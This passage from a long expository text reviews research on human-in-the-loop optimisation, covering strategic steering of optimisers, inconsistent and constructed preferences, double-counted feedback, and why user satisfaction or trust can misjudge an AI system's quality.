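Participants did not clearly gain more control when the work took less effort. Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with typed instructions, and they split evenly on which they would use for their own writing. Their median rating was only 4.5 out of 7 for whether each slider changed just what its name described. Several wanted to combine the sliders with typed instructions, which they weren't supposed to do. Participants rated their success equally in both conditions, but nobody judged the finished texts without knowing how they had been made. Having control can make people more satisfied without improving the result.

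### Answering in order to steer

People can steer a system even when they can only answer its questions. Suppose the program shows the owner a slightly warm picture that she finds ugly. She wants to see much warmer ones, so she places it near "excellent". This is *strategic steering*, which means answering to direct the system rather than to report a preference.

*Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether strategic steering improves an optimiser's performance. In the experiment, 21 people helped an optimiser find the highest point of a curve that only the participants could see. In each round, the optimiser picked a horizontal position and prompted the participant for the curve's height there. The participant could give any height. The screen also showed the optimiser's current estimate of the curve and how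 uncertain that estimate was.

The optimiser found significantly higher points with the participants' answers than with true answers, and its scores rose faster. For example, an optimiser that has found a small peak might next query a point on the lower slope of a much taller one. A true answer would send it back to the small peak, but if the participant exaggerates the point's height, the optimiser explores nearby and finds the taller peak.

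The average distortion was 19.7 on a scale where 100 was the largest the screen allowed, and moderate distortion seemed to work best. Some false answers were not strategic. One of the two participants who did worse than the truthful baseline had misunderstood the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random.

The participants had two advantages that the shop owner lacks. They could see where the highest point was, whereas she may know that she wants a warmer picture without knowing which settings would produce it. Their false answers also did them no harm later, because their score depended only on the highest true point the optimiser had tried. If the owner's program uses what it has learned to edit her next forty photographs, her exaggerated ratings will affect all of them. Steering also requires some idea of how the system works. In a small pilot that did not show the optimiser's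 estimates on the screen, people were much worse at steering.

A program could allow for steering by modelling why people give the answers they do. Katt and Kaski, in *Theory of Mind in Human-in-the-Loop*, a workshop poster from 2025, describe a user who has a goal and some idea of how the program learns. She chooses each answer according to where she expects it to lead:

*P*(answer) ∝ exp( *τ* × *U*(what she expects the program to believe after that answer) )

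The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", *U* measures how well the program's updated estimates would serve the owner's goal, and *τ* sets how reliably she picks the most useful answer. The formula resembles the earlier model of choosing the best of four pictures, except that she is choosing between possible answers. The program uses this formula as the likelihood when it updates its estimates. If she calls a slightly warm picture excellent, an ordinary program infers that she likes that picture. A program with this model also gives weight to the possibility that her ideal is much warmer and that she is trying to move the search towards it.

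This requires much more computation, because the program has to work out what each possible answer would have led it to believe. The answers are also no longer independent, because each depends on what the program had already learned. In Katt and Kaski's simulations, users who understood how an ordinary optimiser learns could steer it to better results than truthful answers produced, but users who misunderstood it harmed the results.

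They also simulated people who labelled only the best and worst items that a recommender system showed them. The system performed poorly with these people, although their approach seems reasonable, but well with people who labelled items at random. Katt and Kaski call their framework preliminary and say they still need to investigate how realistic its users are. If a program assumes the owner is steering it when she is answering honestly, it will misinterpret her answers and may keep showing her pictures that are warmer than she wants.

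### Users who change themselves

People may also change their goals as they learn how a system responds. Rebecca Fiebrink and her colleagues (2011) saw this with the Wekinator, a program for inventing musical instruments. The user records pairs of gestures and sounds, such as an arm position and the note it should produce. A neural network learns from these pairs and fills in sounds for the gestures in between. The user then tests the instrument by playing it.

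Amershi and colleagues report that students using the program learned to spot noise in their own examples and to record clearer ones. Some also adjusted their goals to suit what the network could learn. A professional cellist training it to recognise her gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

The cellist's goal may have stayed the same while her technique changed, so she could record better examples for that goal. A student who settles for a simpler instrument has changed the goal. The instrument would work as intended whether the student had discovered a better idea or given up on a good one. Any gestures recorded for the original idea no longer match the student's goal, but the network will keep learning from them until the student deletes them.

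## When judgements change or conflict during the process

A student who changes their idea for an instrument can delete the gestures recorded for the old one. Two professional 3D artists who spent three months rating an optimiser's output could reset the optimiser and start again. But one of them sometimes changed his goal partway through a job and kept rating without resetting it, so the optimiser learned from ratings for two different goals.

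### The artists and their optimiser

*The Human in the Infinite Loop* (Ou, Buschek and colleagues, 2022) presents the trial as a case study. The artists' company wanted simpler 3D models. A computer draws a 3D model as a mesh of polygons, mostly triangles, and fewer polygons make it faster to draw. An expert may need days or weeks to simplify a large mesh by hand. Automatic methods often give unusable results for large models and awkward shapes, and no method can preserve every geometric property at once. Ou and colleagues wanted the artists' judgement because mesh quality involves trade-offs between several properties, including how the model looks, how neatly the polygon edges follow its shape, and how well it keeps its volume.

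Nine parameters controlled the simplification. Ou and colleagues don't list them, but a later version of the program had five, including the share of polygons to remove and how carefully to preserve borders and hard edges. Artists can take months or years to become productive with a new algorithm, so they were meant to judge the results while Bayesian optimisation set the parameters. In each round the program produced four versions of a model. The artist rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or gave it 0 for faulty geometry, and the program converted the ratings into pairwise preferences.

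The two artists began 549 sequences of this kind. In 415 of them, they stopped at the first four versions without asking the program to optimise. The other 134 sequences lasted 4.1 rounds on average, and 16 of them (11.9%) ended with a satisfactory result.

Ou and colleagues then ran a lab study with 20 people, only four of whom had more than a year's industrial experience in 3D modelling. Each person simplified five models, once with the wireframe visible and once without. They could stop when satisfied, and the researchers ended any sequence that reached the eleventh round. Of the 200 sequences, 97 (48.5%) ended with a satisfactory result.

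In slides for a doctoral defence, Ou labels these two percentages "subjective satisfaction". Each is the percentage of sequences that ended satisfactorily, not a questionnaire score or a percentage of people. The field figure also leaves out the 415 sequences that stopped at once. If the artists stopped because one of the first four versions was good enough, the program was more useful than 11.9% suggests, though not because of the optimiser. If they gave up, the success rate was 16 out of 549, or about 3%. In their published data files, Ou and colleagues describe these sequences only as lacking preference optimisation, which fits either explanation.

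In the lab, only 79 of the 200 sequences reached a fourth round, so at least 24 of the 103 unsatisfactory ones ended within three rounds, long before the limit. Ou and colleagues don't explain why.

### Why the ratings did not rise

If the optimiser had worked as intended, ratings would have started low and scattered, then risen and become less spread out. Ou and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 79 longer lab sequences. In 36, the ratings fluctuated around a constant level. Among the other 43, the average rating rose significantly in four, and the spread narrowed significantly in one. The program's estimate of the best amount of simplification rose in three sequences and fell in six. They conclude that the loop as a whole failed to improve.

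The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Anyone who got a good result within three rounds had already stopped, so failures are overrepresented in the 79 sequences. The usual two-sided trend test can't reach significance with only four rounds, even if every round is better than the last. Rating habits may also have flattened the scores. One of the field artists said he tended to call one model terrible in every round. Someone who does this can't give an average above 4, however good the models become.

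The artists gave somewhat higher ratings to more simplified models. The versions they rated fair had lost a median of 75% of their polygons, and the ones they rated excellent had lost 81%. But the overall relationship was very weak (Kendall's *τ* = 0.07). When two versions differed in both rating and simplification, the more simplified one had the higher rating only about 53 or 54% of the time. In the lab, the overall relationship was indistinguishable from zero, although versions rated excellent were significantly more simplified than those rated good.

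This pattern only shows what the raters liked, though Ou's slides present it as a sign that the optimisation worked. The same pattern would have appeared if the program had picked every setting at random.

### Four explanations and a rival

Ou and colleagues asked the artists about some of their odder ratings. In one round, two identical versions of a head had received a 4 and a 1. A cylinder had received a 3, although it had fewer polygons and better symmetry than a neighbour with a 4. The artist said the neighbour handled the difficult inner edges better, but both had similar defects there. Four versions of a wheel had all received a 5, including one with faulty geometry on the back.

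Ou and colleagues explain such ratings through known weaknesses of human judgement, such as **reliance on familiar examples**. The artist who rated the wheels said that he decided quickly, from the visible part of the tyre and his experience of similar models. That fits the explanation, but he may also not have turned the wheel round, since the program showed it from the front. Showing some artists the back first would have helped to separate these two explanations.

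*Loss aversion* means that people mind losing something more than they value gaining something better. One artist said it was frustrating to see flawed versions after a partly good one. But an optimiser that explores will sometimes produce worse versions, and low ratings for those are accurate. The researchers could have tested for loss aversion by showing the earlier version again, unlabelled, to see whether its rating had changed.

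The third explanation is **diminishing returns**. After several good versions, people may stop noticing further improvements. If so, ratings of good versions should become less consistent as a sequence goes on. The logs might show this pattern, but Ou and colleagues don't report checking for it.

The best supported of the four is that the artists changed their minds. One said he sometimes stopped giving higher scores because he had "decided on a different objective", such as better visual quality with less simplification. His recollection shows that this happened, but not how often.

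None of this tests one explanation against another, and Ou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis finds correlations and doesn't identify causes. They still think the failure probably began with human error, because the program started from the same assumptions in every sequence. That conclusion doesn't follow, since those assumptions could have been unsuitable every time.

The optimiser may also have had too little data. Four ratings give at most six pairwise preferences, so 4.1 rounds give at most about 25, from which the program had to set nine parameters. González and colleagues, whose method Ou and colleagues built on, had tested it with 200 pairwise comparisons on functions of one or two parameters. Ou and colleagues usefully suggest running the optimiser with simulated users whose errors the researchers control. If a perfectly consistent simulated user also got poor results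 after four rounds, the artists' inconsistency would not be needed to explain the failure.

### What a cycle does to the model

Inconsistent answers can still do harm. The Bradley–Terry model fits a cycle of equally strong preferences by giving every option the same utility, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the shop owner prefers picture A to B, B to C, and C to A, and gives each answer once. If the pictures have utilities *a*, *b* and *c*, and the noise level *λ* is 1, the probability of her three answers is

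*P* = *s*(*a* − *b*) × *s*(*b* − *c*) × *s*(*c* − *a*), where *s*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

The three differences always add up to zero, so the model can't make all three answers likely. Equal utilities give the three answers together a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. Utilities of 1, 0 and −1 make the first two answers more probable but the third much less probable, which gives 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6%. Because 12.5% is the highest probability any set of utilities can give, the program learns no order from her answers and will treat the pictures as near ties.

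Now suppose the program asks about A and B again, and she picks A again. The best fit puts A above C by 0.42 and C above B by 0.42, so the program ranks A first, although she said she preferred C to A. The top choice depends on which question the program repeats. If it had repeated the question about B and C instead, and she had again picked B, B would have come first.

A single cycle is weak evidence of anything unusual. If she liked all three pictures equally and chose at random, one in four sets of three answers would form a cycle. With utilities of 1, 0 and −1, about one in eight still would.

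Repeated cycles reveal more, because under the model a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction, whatever the utilities. If she goes through the three pairs many times and produces six cycles, the chance that all six run the same way is 1 in 32. If they do, random error is a poor explanation. She may be judging each pair by a different quality, perhaps warmth for A and B, sharpness for B and C, and the background for C and A.

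### Preferences that form during the questions

A person may also give conflicting answers because she had no settled preference beforehand. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews two decades of evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that the form of the question affects what they construct.

The best-known evidence comes from gambles. In 1973, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, in which people played with chips worth 25 cents each. One pair of bets was:

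- **The safer bet:** an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- **The long shot:** a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

The safer bet and the long shot are both worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when the researchers asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. This is called a *preference reversal*, because two ways of asking which bet someone values more produce opposite answers.

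A person whose valuations conflict with her choices can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she values the long shot at 12 chips and the safer bet at 10, but would rather have the safer bet. A dealer can sell her the long shot for 12 chips, swap it for the safer bet, then buy that back for 10, leaving her two chips poorer and with no bet. In an earlier experiment, some people stuck with answers that made this possible.

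The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that psychologists had run the experiments. They then designed their own experiments to address these objections, but the reversals still occurred.

Reversals usually happen because people value a bet differently when they price it than when they choose, although they look like cycles. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) added a sum of money that lay between the prices a person had given the two bets, and had the person choose between that sum and each bet. Only 10% of the reversals were cycles, in which the person preferred the long shot to the money, the money to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. In the other 90%, prices and choices disagreed about the same bet, most often because people had priced the long shot above the sum but then chose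 the sum over it.

The researchers suggest that a question about money draws attention to the amounts at stake. Consistent with this explanation, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners.

Choosing has its own bias towards whatever seems most important. In one experiment, 67% of people who chose directly between two road-safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% of them would have picked that programme.

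A photo editor that asks users both to rate pictures and to choose between them could produce conflicts that neither method would produce alone. A user might rate the warmer picture higher, then choose the sharper one because sharpness is easier to justify, and neither answer is necessarily the user's true preference.

Researchers dispute how far this idea applies. Slovic applies it to complex, important and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, and people don't need to construct a preference for more money over less. Economists eventually eliminated the preference reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they may have learned to give answers that avoided the penalties. More questions should bring the program closer to the owner's taste if she is discovering it, but if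 she is constructing it, the program's choice of pictures helps determine what she ends up wanting.

### Telling error, change and absence apart

An optimiser cannot determine from one contradiction whether a user made a mistake, changed her mind or never had a preference. If she prefers A to B strongly enough to pick it 88% of the time, two answers to the same question will conflict about 21% of the time, compared with 50% if she likes both equally.

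Several repeats reveal more, especially if the program spaces them out and varies the form of the question:

| Cause of the conflict | Same question, soon after | Same question, much later | Same pair, different form of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Usually the same answer | The same answer about as often as before | Usually the same answer |
| Lasting change | Usually the same answer | Usually the opposite answer | Usually agrees with her latest answers |
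| No settled preference | May vary, or repeat the first answer | May depend on what she has just seen | May reverse |

Suppose a user picks option A five times, then option B five times. Five As and five Bs can appear in 252 orders, and only two keep the As together and the Bs together. If the order were random, a split this clean would occur less than 1% of the time, so the user has probably changed their mind.

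Few people would tolerate being asked the same question ten times, and those who did would remember their earlier answers and might repeat them to seem consistent. The program can reduce this problem by repeating several pairs a few times each, swapping which option appears on the left, and mixing in new pairs. Someone who keeps choosing each option about half the time may like them equally or be unable to compare them. The program can check which is true by slightly improving one option.

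Repeating a question can't reveal an error that is the same every time. For example, repetition can reveal the error caused by the night mode on the owner's screen only if the program asks again during the day.

### Counting the same data twice

People's answers can also look more reliable than they are because the program has influenced them. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, studied what happens when a program shows people what it has learned from its training data and then asks for their advice. If the data contain an accidental pattern, people may repeat it as their own opinion. The program then counts the same pattern twice. This leads to *overfitting*, in which a model fits the accidents of its training data and predicts new cases less well.

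Their program predicted the star ratings of Amazon kitchen products from the words in reviews. The researchers trained it on 500 reviews and tested it on another 4,649. Participants used a slider to set the probability that each of 70 words and phrases was relevant to the rating. The sliders started at zero for 23 people and at the program's estimates for 22 others, who knew this.

Suppose the program shows a probability of 70% for "buy this", and a participant leaves the slider there. She may have no opinion of her own, but a program that treats her answer as independent evidence will multiply its odds by hers. Odds of 70 to 30 are about 2.33 to 1, and squaring them gives about 5.44 to 1, so the program's estimate rises to 84% because she accepted its original estimate.

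Daee and colleagues correct this by assuming that she combined the program's estimate with her own knowledge rationally. They can then work backwards and divide out what the program had shown her:

odds from her own knowledge = odds of her answer / odds she was shown

If she leaves the slider at the estimate of 70%, the result is 1, so her answer adds nothing. An answer that differs from the estimate counts for more. The program estimated a 16% probability that the word "recommend" was relevant, while people who saw that estimate gave 74% on average. If someone answered 74%, the odds from her own knowledge would be the odds of her answer (2.85) divided by the odds of the estimate (0.19), or about 15 to 1 that the word is relevant.

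Without advice, the average squared error of the predicted star ratings was 1.835. Advice from people who saw the estimates reduced it to 1.744, and the correction reduced it further to 1.705. The predictions improved for all 22 people. The average correlation between their answers and the program's estimates fell from 0.46 before the correction to nearly zero after it.

This is good evidence that the correction helped on this task, but weaker evidence that showing the estimates did harm. Feedback from people whose sliders started at zero reduced the error to 1.749, almost the same as the uncorrected figure for the group that saw the estimates. Starting at zero may also have pulled their answers down. Ten of the 22 people who saw the estimates said they had not considered them much. If that were strictly true, the correction would have discounted opinions that were independent of the estimates.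 Daee and colleagues accept that people aren't fully rational, and expect a correction to help as long as it captures the main sources of error.

The photo editor would have the same problem if, to save the owner work, it placed each new picture where it predicted she would rank it. If she left a picture near "excellent", she might agree with the placement or might not have bothered to move it.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

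Ou and colleagues proposed several remedies for inconsistent judgement but did not test them. Some problems in their study needed technical fixes rather than psychological ones. A program could have compared the meshes to avoid showing the same head twice, and an automatic check for faulty geometry might have caught the damaged wheel.

**A visible history** would let users save good versions and compare new ones with them. Ou and colleagues expect this to make ratings more consistent between rounds and reduce the fear of losing a good result. The closest evidence comes from the CueFlik experiment, in which people trained better classifiers when they could undo steps and return to earlier models. However, that experiment changed several features at once, and its users were teaching a classifier rather than ranking by taste. A history also makes each answer depend more on earlier ones, so treating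 answers as independent becomes even less justified.

Repeating items would reveal some inconsistencies but would require extra rounds. Ou and colleagues point out that a consistency check assumes stable preferences, so a program shouldn't treat every changed answer as a mistake. The market experiments don't show that repetition alone makes people consistent, because the traders also received feedback and faced penalties.

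An "I don't know" button keeps some arbitrary answers out of the data. People used it in the comparison of six interfaces, but every interface had one, so the experiment couldn't show whether it improves results. The 0 on the artists' scale meant that the geometry was faulty, so it couldn't serve as an "I don't know" answer.

Models that let preferences drift give recent answers more weight. If every answer counts equally, an owner who has picked a brightness of 0.3 over 0.7 five times needs six opposite answers to change the recommendation. If each answer loses a fifth of its weight whenever a new one arrives, she needs only three. But under this rule, the combined weight of her answers never exceeds that of five new ones, so the program can't average out random errors over a long session. It will also respond to a passing mood as readily as to a lasting change. Ou and colleagues call for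 systems that detect changes in preference, but their optimiser assumed that preferences were stable.

**A stated goal** could help the program distinguish a change of mind from an error, but stating one isn't enough by itself. The lab participants were told to balance simplification against loss of quality, and more than half of their sequences still ended unsatisfactorily. Each person had to decide where the balance lay, and that could shift from round to round. A program could ask users to state the balance they want and give them a button to report a change. The artist who switched to visual quality could then have told the program to set aside his earlier scores except the zeros, because faulty geometry is faulty under either goal.

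## What a satisfied user does and does not show

Stating a goal helps a program interpret a person's answers, but someone with a clear and steady goal can still be happy with a poor result. The shop owner stopped after nine rounds and said she was very satisfied, but in the morning her scarlet coat looked crimson.

People who build and study these systems use satisfaction in three ways. It can be the goal, as when the owner wants a holiday picture she will enjoy seeing in her hallway. Her satisfaction then means success, at least for that evening. It can also be the signal to stop, since the photo editor keeps producing pictures until she is happy with one or the rounds run out. In that case, it shows only that a picture met the standard she was applying. Researchers also use satisfaction as evidence that a result is good or that an optimiser works, but it is evidence of quality only to the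 extent that a worse picture would have left her less satisfied.

### Two satisfied users

Suppose a program ignores its users' answers, and the quality of each new picture is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, regardless of earlier pictures. One user accepts the first picture above 60. Since 40% of pictures pass, she needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 tries on average, and the picture she accepts has an average quality of 80, halfway between 60 and 100. Another user accepts the first picture above 90, so he needs ten tries on average and ends up with an average quality of 95. Both stop satisfied, so asking whether they are satisfied would not reveal the average gap of 15 points between their pictures, or that the program learned nothing from their answers.

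Satisficing at 60 can still be sensible. If a user already has a picture worth *t*, the next one beats it with probability (100 − *t*)/100, and by (100 − *t*)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain from another try is therefore (100 − *t*)²/200, and the user should stop once this is less than the effort of looking. Another try gains 8 points on average for a user with a picture worth 60, and half a point for a user with one worth 90. Stopping is a good choice for both if another round takes effort worth 8 points to the first user and half a point to the second.

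A worse program could satisfy her too. If its pictures never scored above 70, she would need seven tries on average and would accept a picture that scored about 65. The extra tries would indicate a problem, but her answer at the end might not.

The more demanding user can get a better picture and be less happy with it. Suppose satisfaction depends on how far a picture exceeds the user's threshold. Her picture exceeds hers by 20 points on average, and his exceeds his by only 5. If the program stops after twenty tries, he fails to find a picture above 90 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). In those sessions, the best picture he saw is worth 86 on average, so he leaves dissatisfied even though it is better than the average picture that satisfies her. *Doing better but feeling worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) describes this pattern in people looking for the best possible job.

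### Novices and experienced users

In a study of 60 people, Ou and colleagues tested how expertise affects satisfaction. Twenty used the photo editor, twenty ranked computer-written summaries of news articles, and twenty ranked simplified 3D models. The researchers scored expertise by combining people's ratings of their own skill, their months of work experience and how recently they had done such work. They divided the participants in each task into novice, intermediate and experienced groups of six or seven. They expected the experienced people to get better results and be more satisfied.

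Satisfaction fell as expertise rose, and the effect was large (*F*(2,51) = 7.56, *p* = .001, *η*² = 0.23). Quality measures hardly differed between novices and experienced people. Ou and colleagues conclude that novices reached an expert level of quality, stopped sooner and were more satisfied.

Novices and experienced people stopped after significantly different numbers of rounds for the photographs (*p* = .008), but not for the summaries (*p* = .953) or the 3D models (*p* = .751).

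The claim about quality rests on finding no significant difference, which doesn't rule out a real one when the groups are this small. The estimate for summary length is fairly precise. Experienced people's summaries were 0.2 words shorter, out of about 53, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 words shorter to 2.1 words longer. For photo brightness, the estimated difference was 0.8, but the interval ran from −10.4 to 11.9. The photo measures also record only how much a picture changed from the original, so an improved picture and a ruined one could get the same score.

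For the 3D models, the two groups differed significantly on one measure, the distance between the simplified surface and the original (*p* = .046). Ou and colleagues write that experienced people kept this distance lower, but their coefficient is positive, which would normally mean that experienced people's models were further from the original.

Even the experienced people had limited experience. Nobody called themselves an expert in photo editing or 3D modelling. Of the twenty people who judged 3D models, twelve had never worked in the field and the other eight had less than a year's experience.

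The finding on satisfaction is stronger, though part of it may come from the questionnaire. One of the four questions in the satisfaction score asked whether people thought they could do better themselves. A skilled photo editor can say yes about a picture she likes, which lowers her score. The four answers tended to be correlated (Cronbach's *α* = 0.72), but the reported test covers only the combined score, so it doesn't show how much of the effect depends on that question.

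It is also unclear whether the optimiser helped anyone. People's ratings started at an average of about 0.52 and rose by about 0.002 per round, or about 0.04 over twenty rounds. The summaries' length and quality scores did not change significantly over the rounds, and neither did most of the photo measures, although Ou and colleagues write that both novices and experienced people improved the objective measures. The two groups might have got similar results because the optimiser helped both or because it helped neither.

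A program that picked settings at random would have helped distinguish these possibilities. Ou and colleagues consider a simulated user who answers at random, but they argue that even this user would reach a good result given unlimited time, whereas their participants had twenty rounds.

They explain the lower satisfaction by saying that experienced people judge a result by more qualities than the program can adjust. No combination of the photo editor's five settings will straighten the coat's collar. A photographer who notices the collar will keep looking for a better version, and will still be dissatisfied with the best one the program can produce. On this account, a novice who doesn't notice the collar stops sooner and is more satisfied because they expect less. Ou draws a similar contrast from the 3D-model trial, where people in the lab seemed easier to satisfy than the professional artists,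 though the lab models were simpler.

### Correcting a system that never learns

People can judge a system too generously when they expect little of it, and too harshly when they have put effort into it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people reviewed 90 images in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand and put mistakes in 18 of the images.

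Some participants only said whether the program got each image right or wrong. The others also had to correct the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and the researchers told them that the program would learn from these corrections between rounds. A 45-second pause after each round made this claim more believable. The accuracy actually followed a script in which, over three rounds, it rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%.

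People who corrected the program's mistakes rated its accuracy lower (*F*(1,147) = 6.99, *p* < .01) and trusted it less (*F*(1,147) = 7.61, *p* < .01) than people who made no corrections, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to trust the program more if it seemed to improve in response to their corrections. They suggest that people remember a mistake better after spending time correcting it, which would have lowered their opinion of the program even though it made the same number of mistakes for everyone.

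People were better at judging the direction of change. Those who saw accuracy rise rated the change most positively, followed by those who saw it stay level and then those who saw it fall. But they were wrong about the cause. Corrections had no effect, yet among the people who made them, those who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the program was using their input correctly than those who saw it stay level.

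In the 2020 experiment, only the people who made corrections believed that the program was learning. To separate the effects of correcting and believing, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) compared four groups, 107 people in all. Participants either made corrections or only said whether the program was right or wrong, and either were or weren't told that it would learn. The program's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

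Hearing that the program would learn made no significant difference. The tests for this experiment also found no significant effect of making corrections on trust or perceived accuracy, although Honeycutt and colleagues say in their summary that corrections lowered both. The effect on perceived accuracy was close to significance (*F*(1,103) = 3.71). The only significant effect of making corrections was that people thought the program had changed for the worse. Two of the four groups consisted of people from the 2020 experiment, so this is not an independent check of the earlier result. The evidence that effort lowers trust is therefore weaker than the summary suggests.

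Honeycutt and colleagues then ran two experiments with a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, again with 80% accuracy in every round. The program listed the five words that had most influenced each decision. One group of participants only reviewed the results, a second corrected the program's decisions and rated its words, and a third also chose better words. Choosing words is partly a matter of opinion, unlike deciding whether an image contains a face.

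This time, making corrections did not lower trust or perceived accuracy, but all three groups thought the program was getting more accurate when it wasn't. The first of the two experiments tested 144 online workers, who all saw the passages in the same order. In the second, Honeycutt and colleagues varied the order for 94 students, who also thought the program was improving.

They suggest that people enjoy bringing a program closer to their own way of thinking. A sense of control could explain why making corrections did no harm here, but it can't explain the imagined improvement, because people who only reviewed the results also saw it, and nobody had told them that the program would learn. Honeycutt and colleagues also suggest that people may have come to accept the program's reasoning as they got used to it, which is a better explanation for the imagined improvement. They acknowledge that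 the face and textbook experiments differed in more than subjectivity, since only the textbook program gave reasons for its decisions.

The photo editor's satisfaction score includes a question about whether people felt the results improved from round to round. In the textbook experiments, people would have reported an improvement in a program that had not changed.

### A little control

A small amount of control can change how people feel about a system, even if it barely changes the results. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015 that people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it would still improve their results. In 2018 they reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly.

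A slight modification can't improve accuracy much, so users probably like it in large part because it gives them a say. If an algorithm predicts better than its user, as formulas often did in Grove and Meehl's review, letting her adjust it slightly may persuade her to rely on it and so improve her decisions. But the same adjustment could also persuade her to rely on a bad algorithm, so her willingness to use an algorithm is weak evidence that it is good.

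Honeycutt and colleagues also describe Denis Parra and Peter Brusilovsky's study of a program that recommended research papers. Users who could adjust how the program weighed its sources found the same recommendations more relevant than users who couldn't. They also tended to accept recommendations right after making an adjustment. Since the recommendations were the same, the sense of control must have affected people's judgement of them. A shop owner who has just moved a slider may like the next picture better for the same reason.

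### Liking the less helpful explanation

People can also prefer a system that leaves them more likely to make a mistake. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a certain percentage. A simulated AI recommended an answer, which was right 75% of the time, and explained it either by showing four similar plates with known fat content or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

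The 65 people who received explanations saw one kind for twelve plates and the other kind for another twelve. Most of them preferred the AI that listed ingredients (63%), trusted it more (65%) and found it more helpful (68%). Their answers don't support that preference:

| | With similar plates | With a list of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

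The difference was small and not significant when the AI was right, but it was larger and significant when the AI was wrong. People did about equally well overall because the AI was right three times out of four. In a setting where its mistakes had serious consequences, the explanation that people liked less would have been the better choice.

Buçinca and colleagues think the cause was mental effort. Checking a list of ingredients takes more thought than comparing pictures, and people may have accepted the AI's answer to avoid the effort. They may also have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI. Another likely cause is that each person judged a plate with only one kind of explanation, so nobody could see which of their answers would have been different with the other.

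People's preference also depended on their task. In a separate experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and 62% of them preferred the AI that showed similar plates. Another 11 people gave their own answers while thinking aloud, and eight of them also preferred the similar plates. Predicting and thinking aloud both make people pay attention to the explanation, which they can otherwise ignore. A company that ran only one of these tests could have picked either explanation as its users' favourite, depending on which one it ran.

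Satisfaction was a better guide to whether explanations were worth having at all. People who received explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations (an average rating of 3.56 out of 5, against 3.17), and they also gave more correct answers (74% against 68%).

Other studies that Buçinca and colleagues cite found wider gaps between how people felt and how they performed. Green and Chen found that the more confident people were in their performance, the worse they tended to do. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave people either truthful explanations of a biased model, which revealed its bias, or misleading ones, which didn't. People trusted the model almost ten times as much when the explanations were misleading.

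### Believing that AI helps

Expectations can affect people's opinion of an AI that doesn't exist. In the two experiments in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), 369 and 100 people worked on word puzzles. Some believed that an adaptive AI was supporting them, but nobody had AI support, and the puzzles were equally difficult for everyone. The belief raised people's expectations of their own performance, even after they had finished the puzzles.

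People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles. That correlation doesn't prove that expecting to do well helped them, since good puzzle solvers may have known they were good. Stronger evidence comes from *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), in which researchers told participants to expect poor results from a fake AI. The participants still performed better and responded faster when they believed they had its help.

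A designer who tests a new assistant might therefore find that people like it and work better with it, even if the assistant contributes nothing. Measuring performance instead of using a questionnaire would not remove this problem.

Politeness can also raise ratings, because someone who expects nothing from a program may still praise it to the researcher who seems to have built it. Politeness mostly affects what people say, so it is more likely to explain a high questionnaire score than faster responses. The experiments with fake systems can't fully separate politeness from expectation, because telling people that an AI is helping them also hints at what the researchers want to find.

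Experienced professionals can also misjudge whether a real AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a trial with sixteen software developers working on real tasks from their own long-running projects. The developers believed AI had made them faster, but according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, the trial measured a slowdown.

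The likely cause is again that they could not see the alternative. A developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. She has to compare the time she spent with a guess, and she may guess that working without AI would have been slower partly because typing less felt easier.

The trial tested the AI models of early 2025, and newer ones are far more capable, so it is poor evidence of how AI affects developers' speed now. METR ran a follow-up in February 2026 but warned of selection effects, which could arise if, for example, developers who rely heavily on AI refuse to join a trial that sometimes forbids it. It called the result for newly recruited developers "very weak evidence". The follow-up doesn't settle how much faster or slower AI makes developers. Even if AI does speed them up today, that would not show that the developers in the first trial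 judged their own speed correctly.

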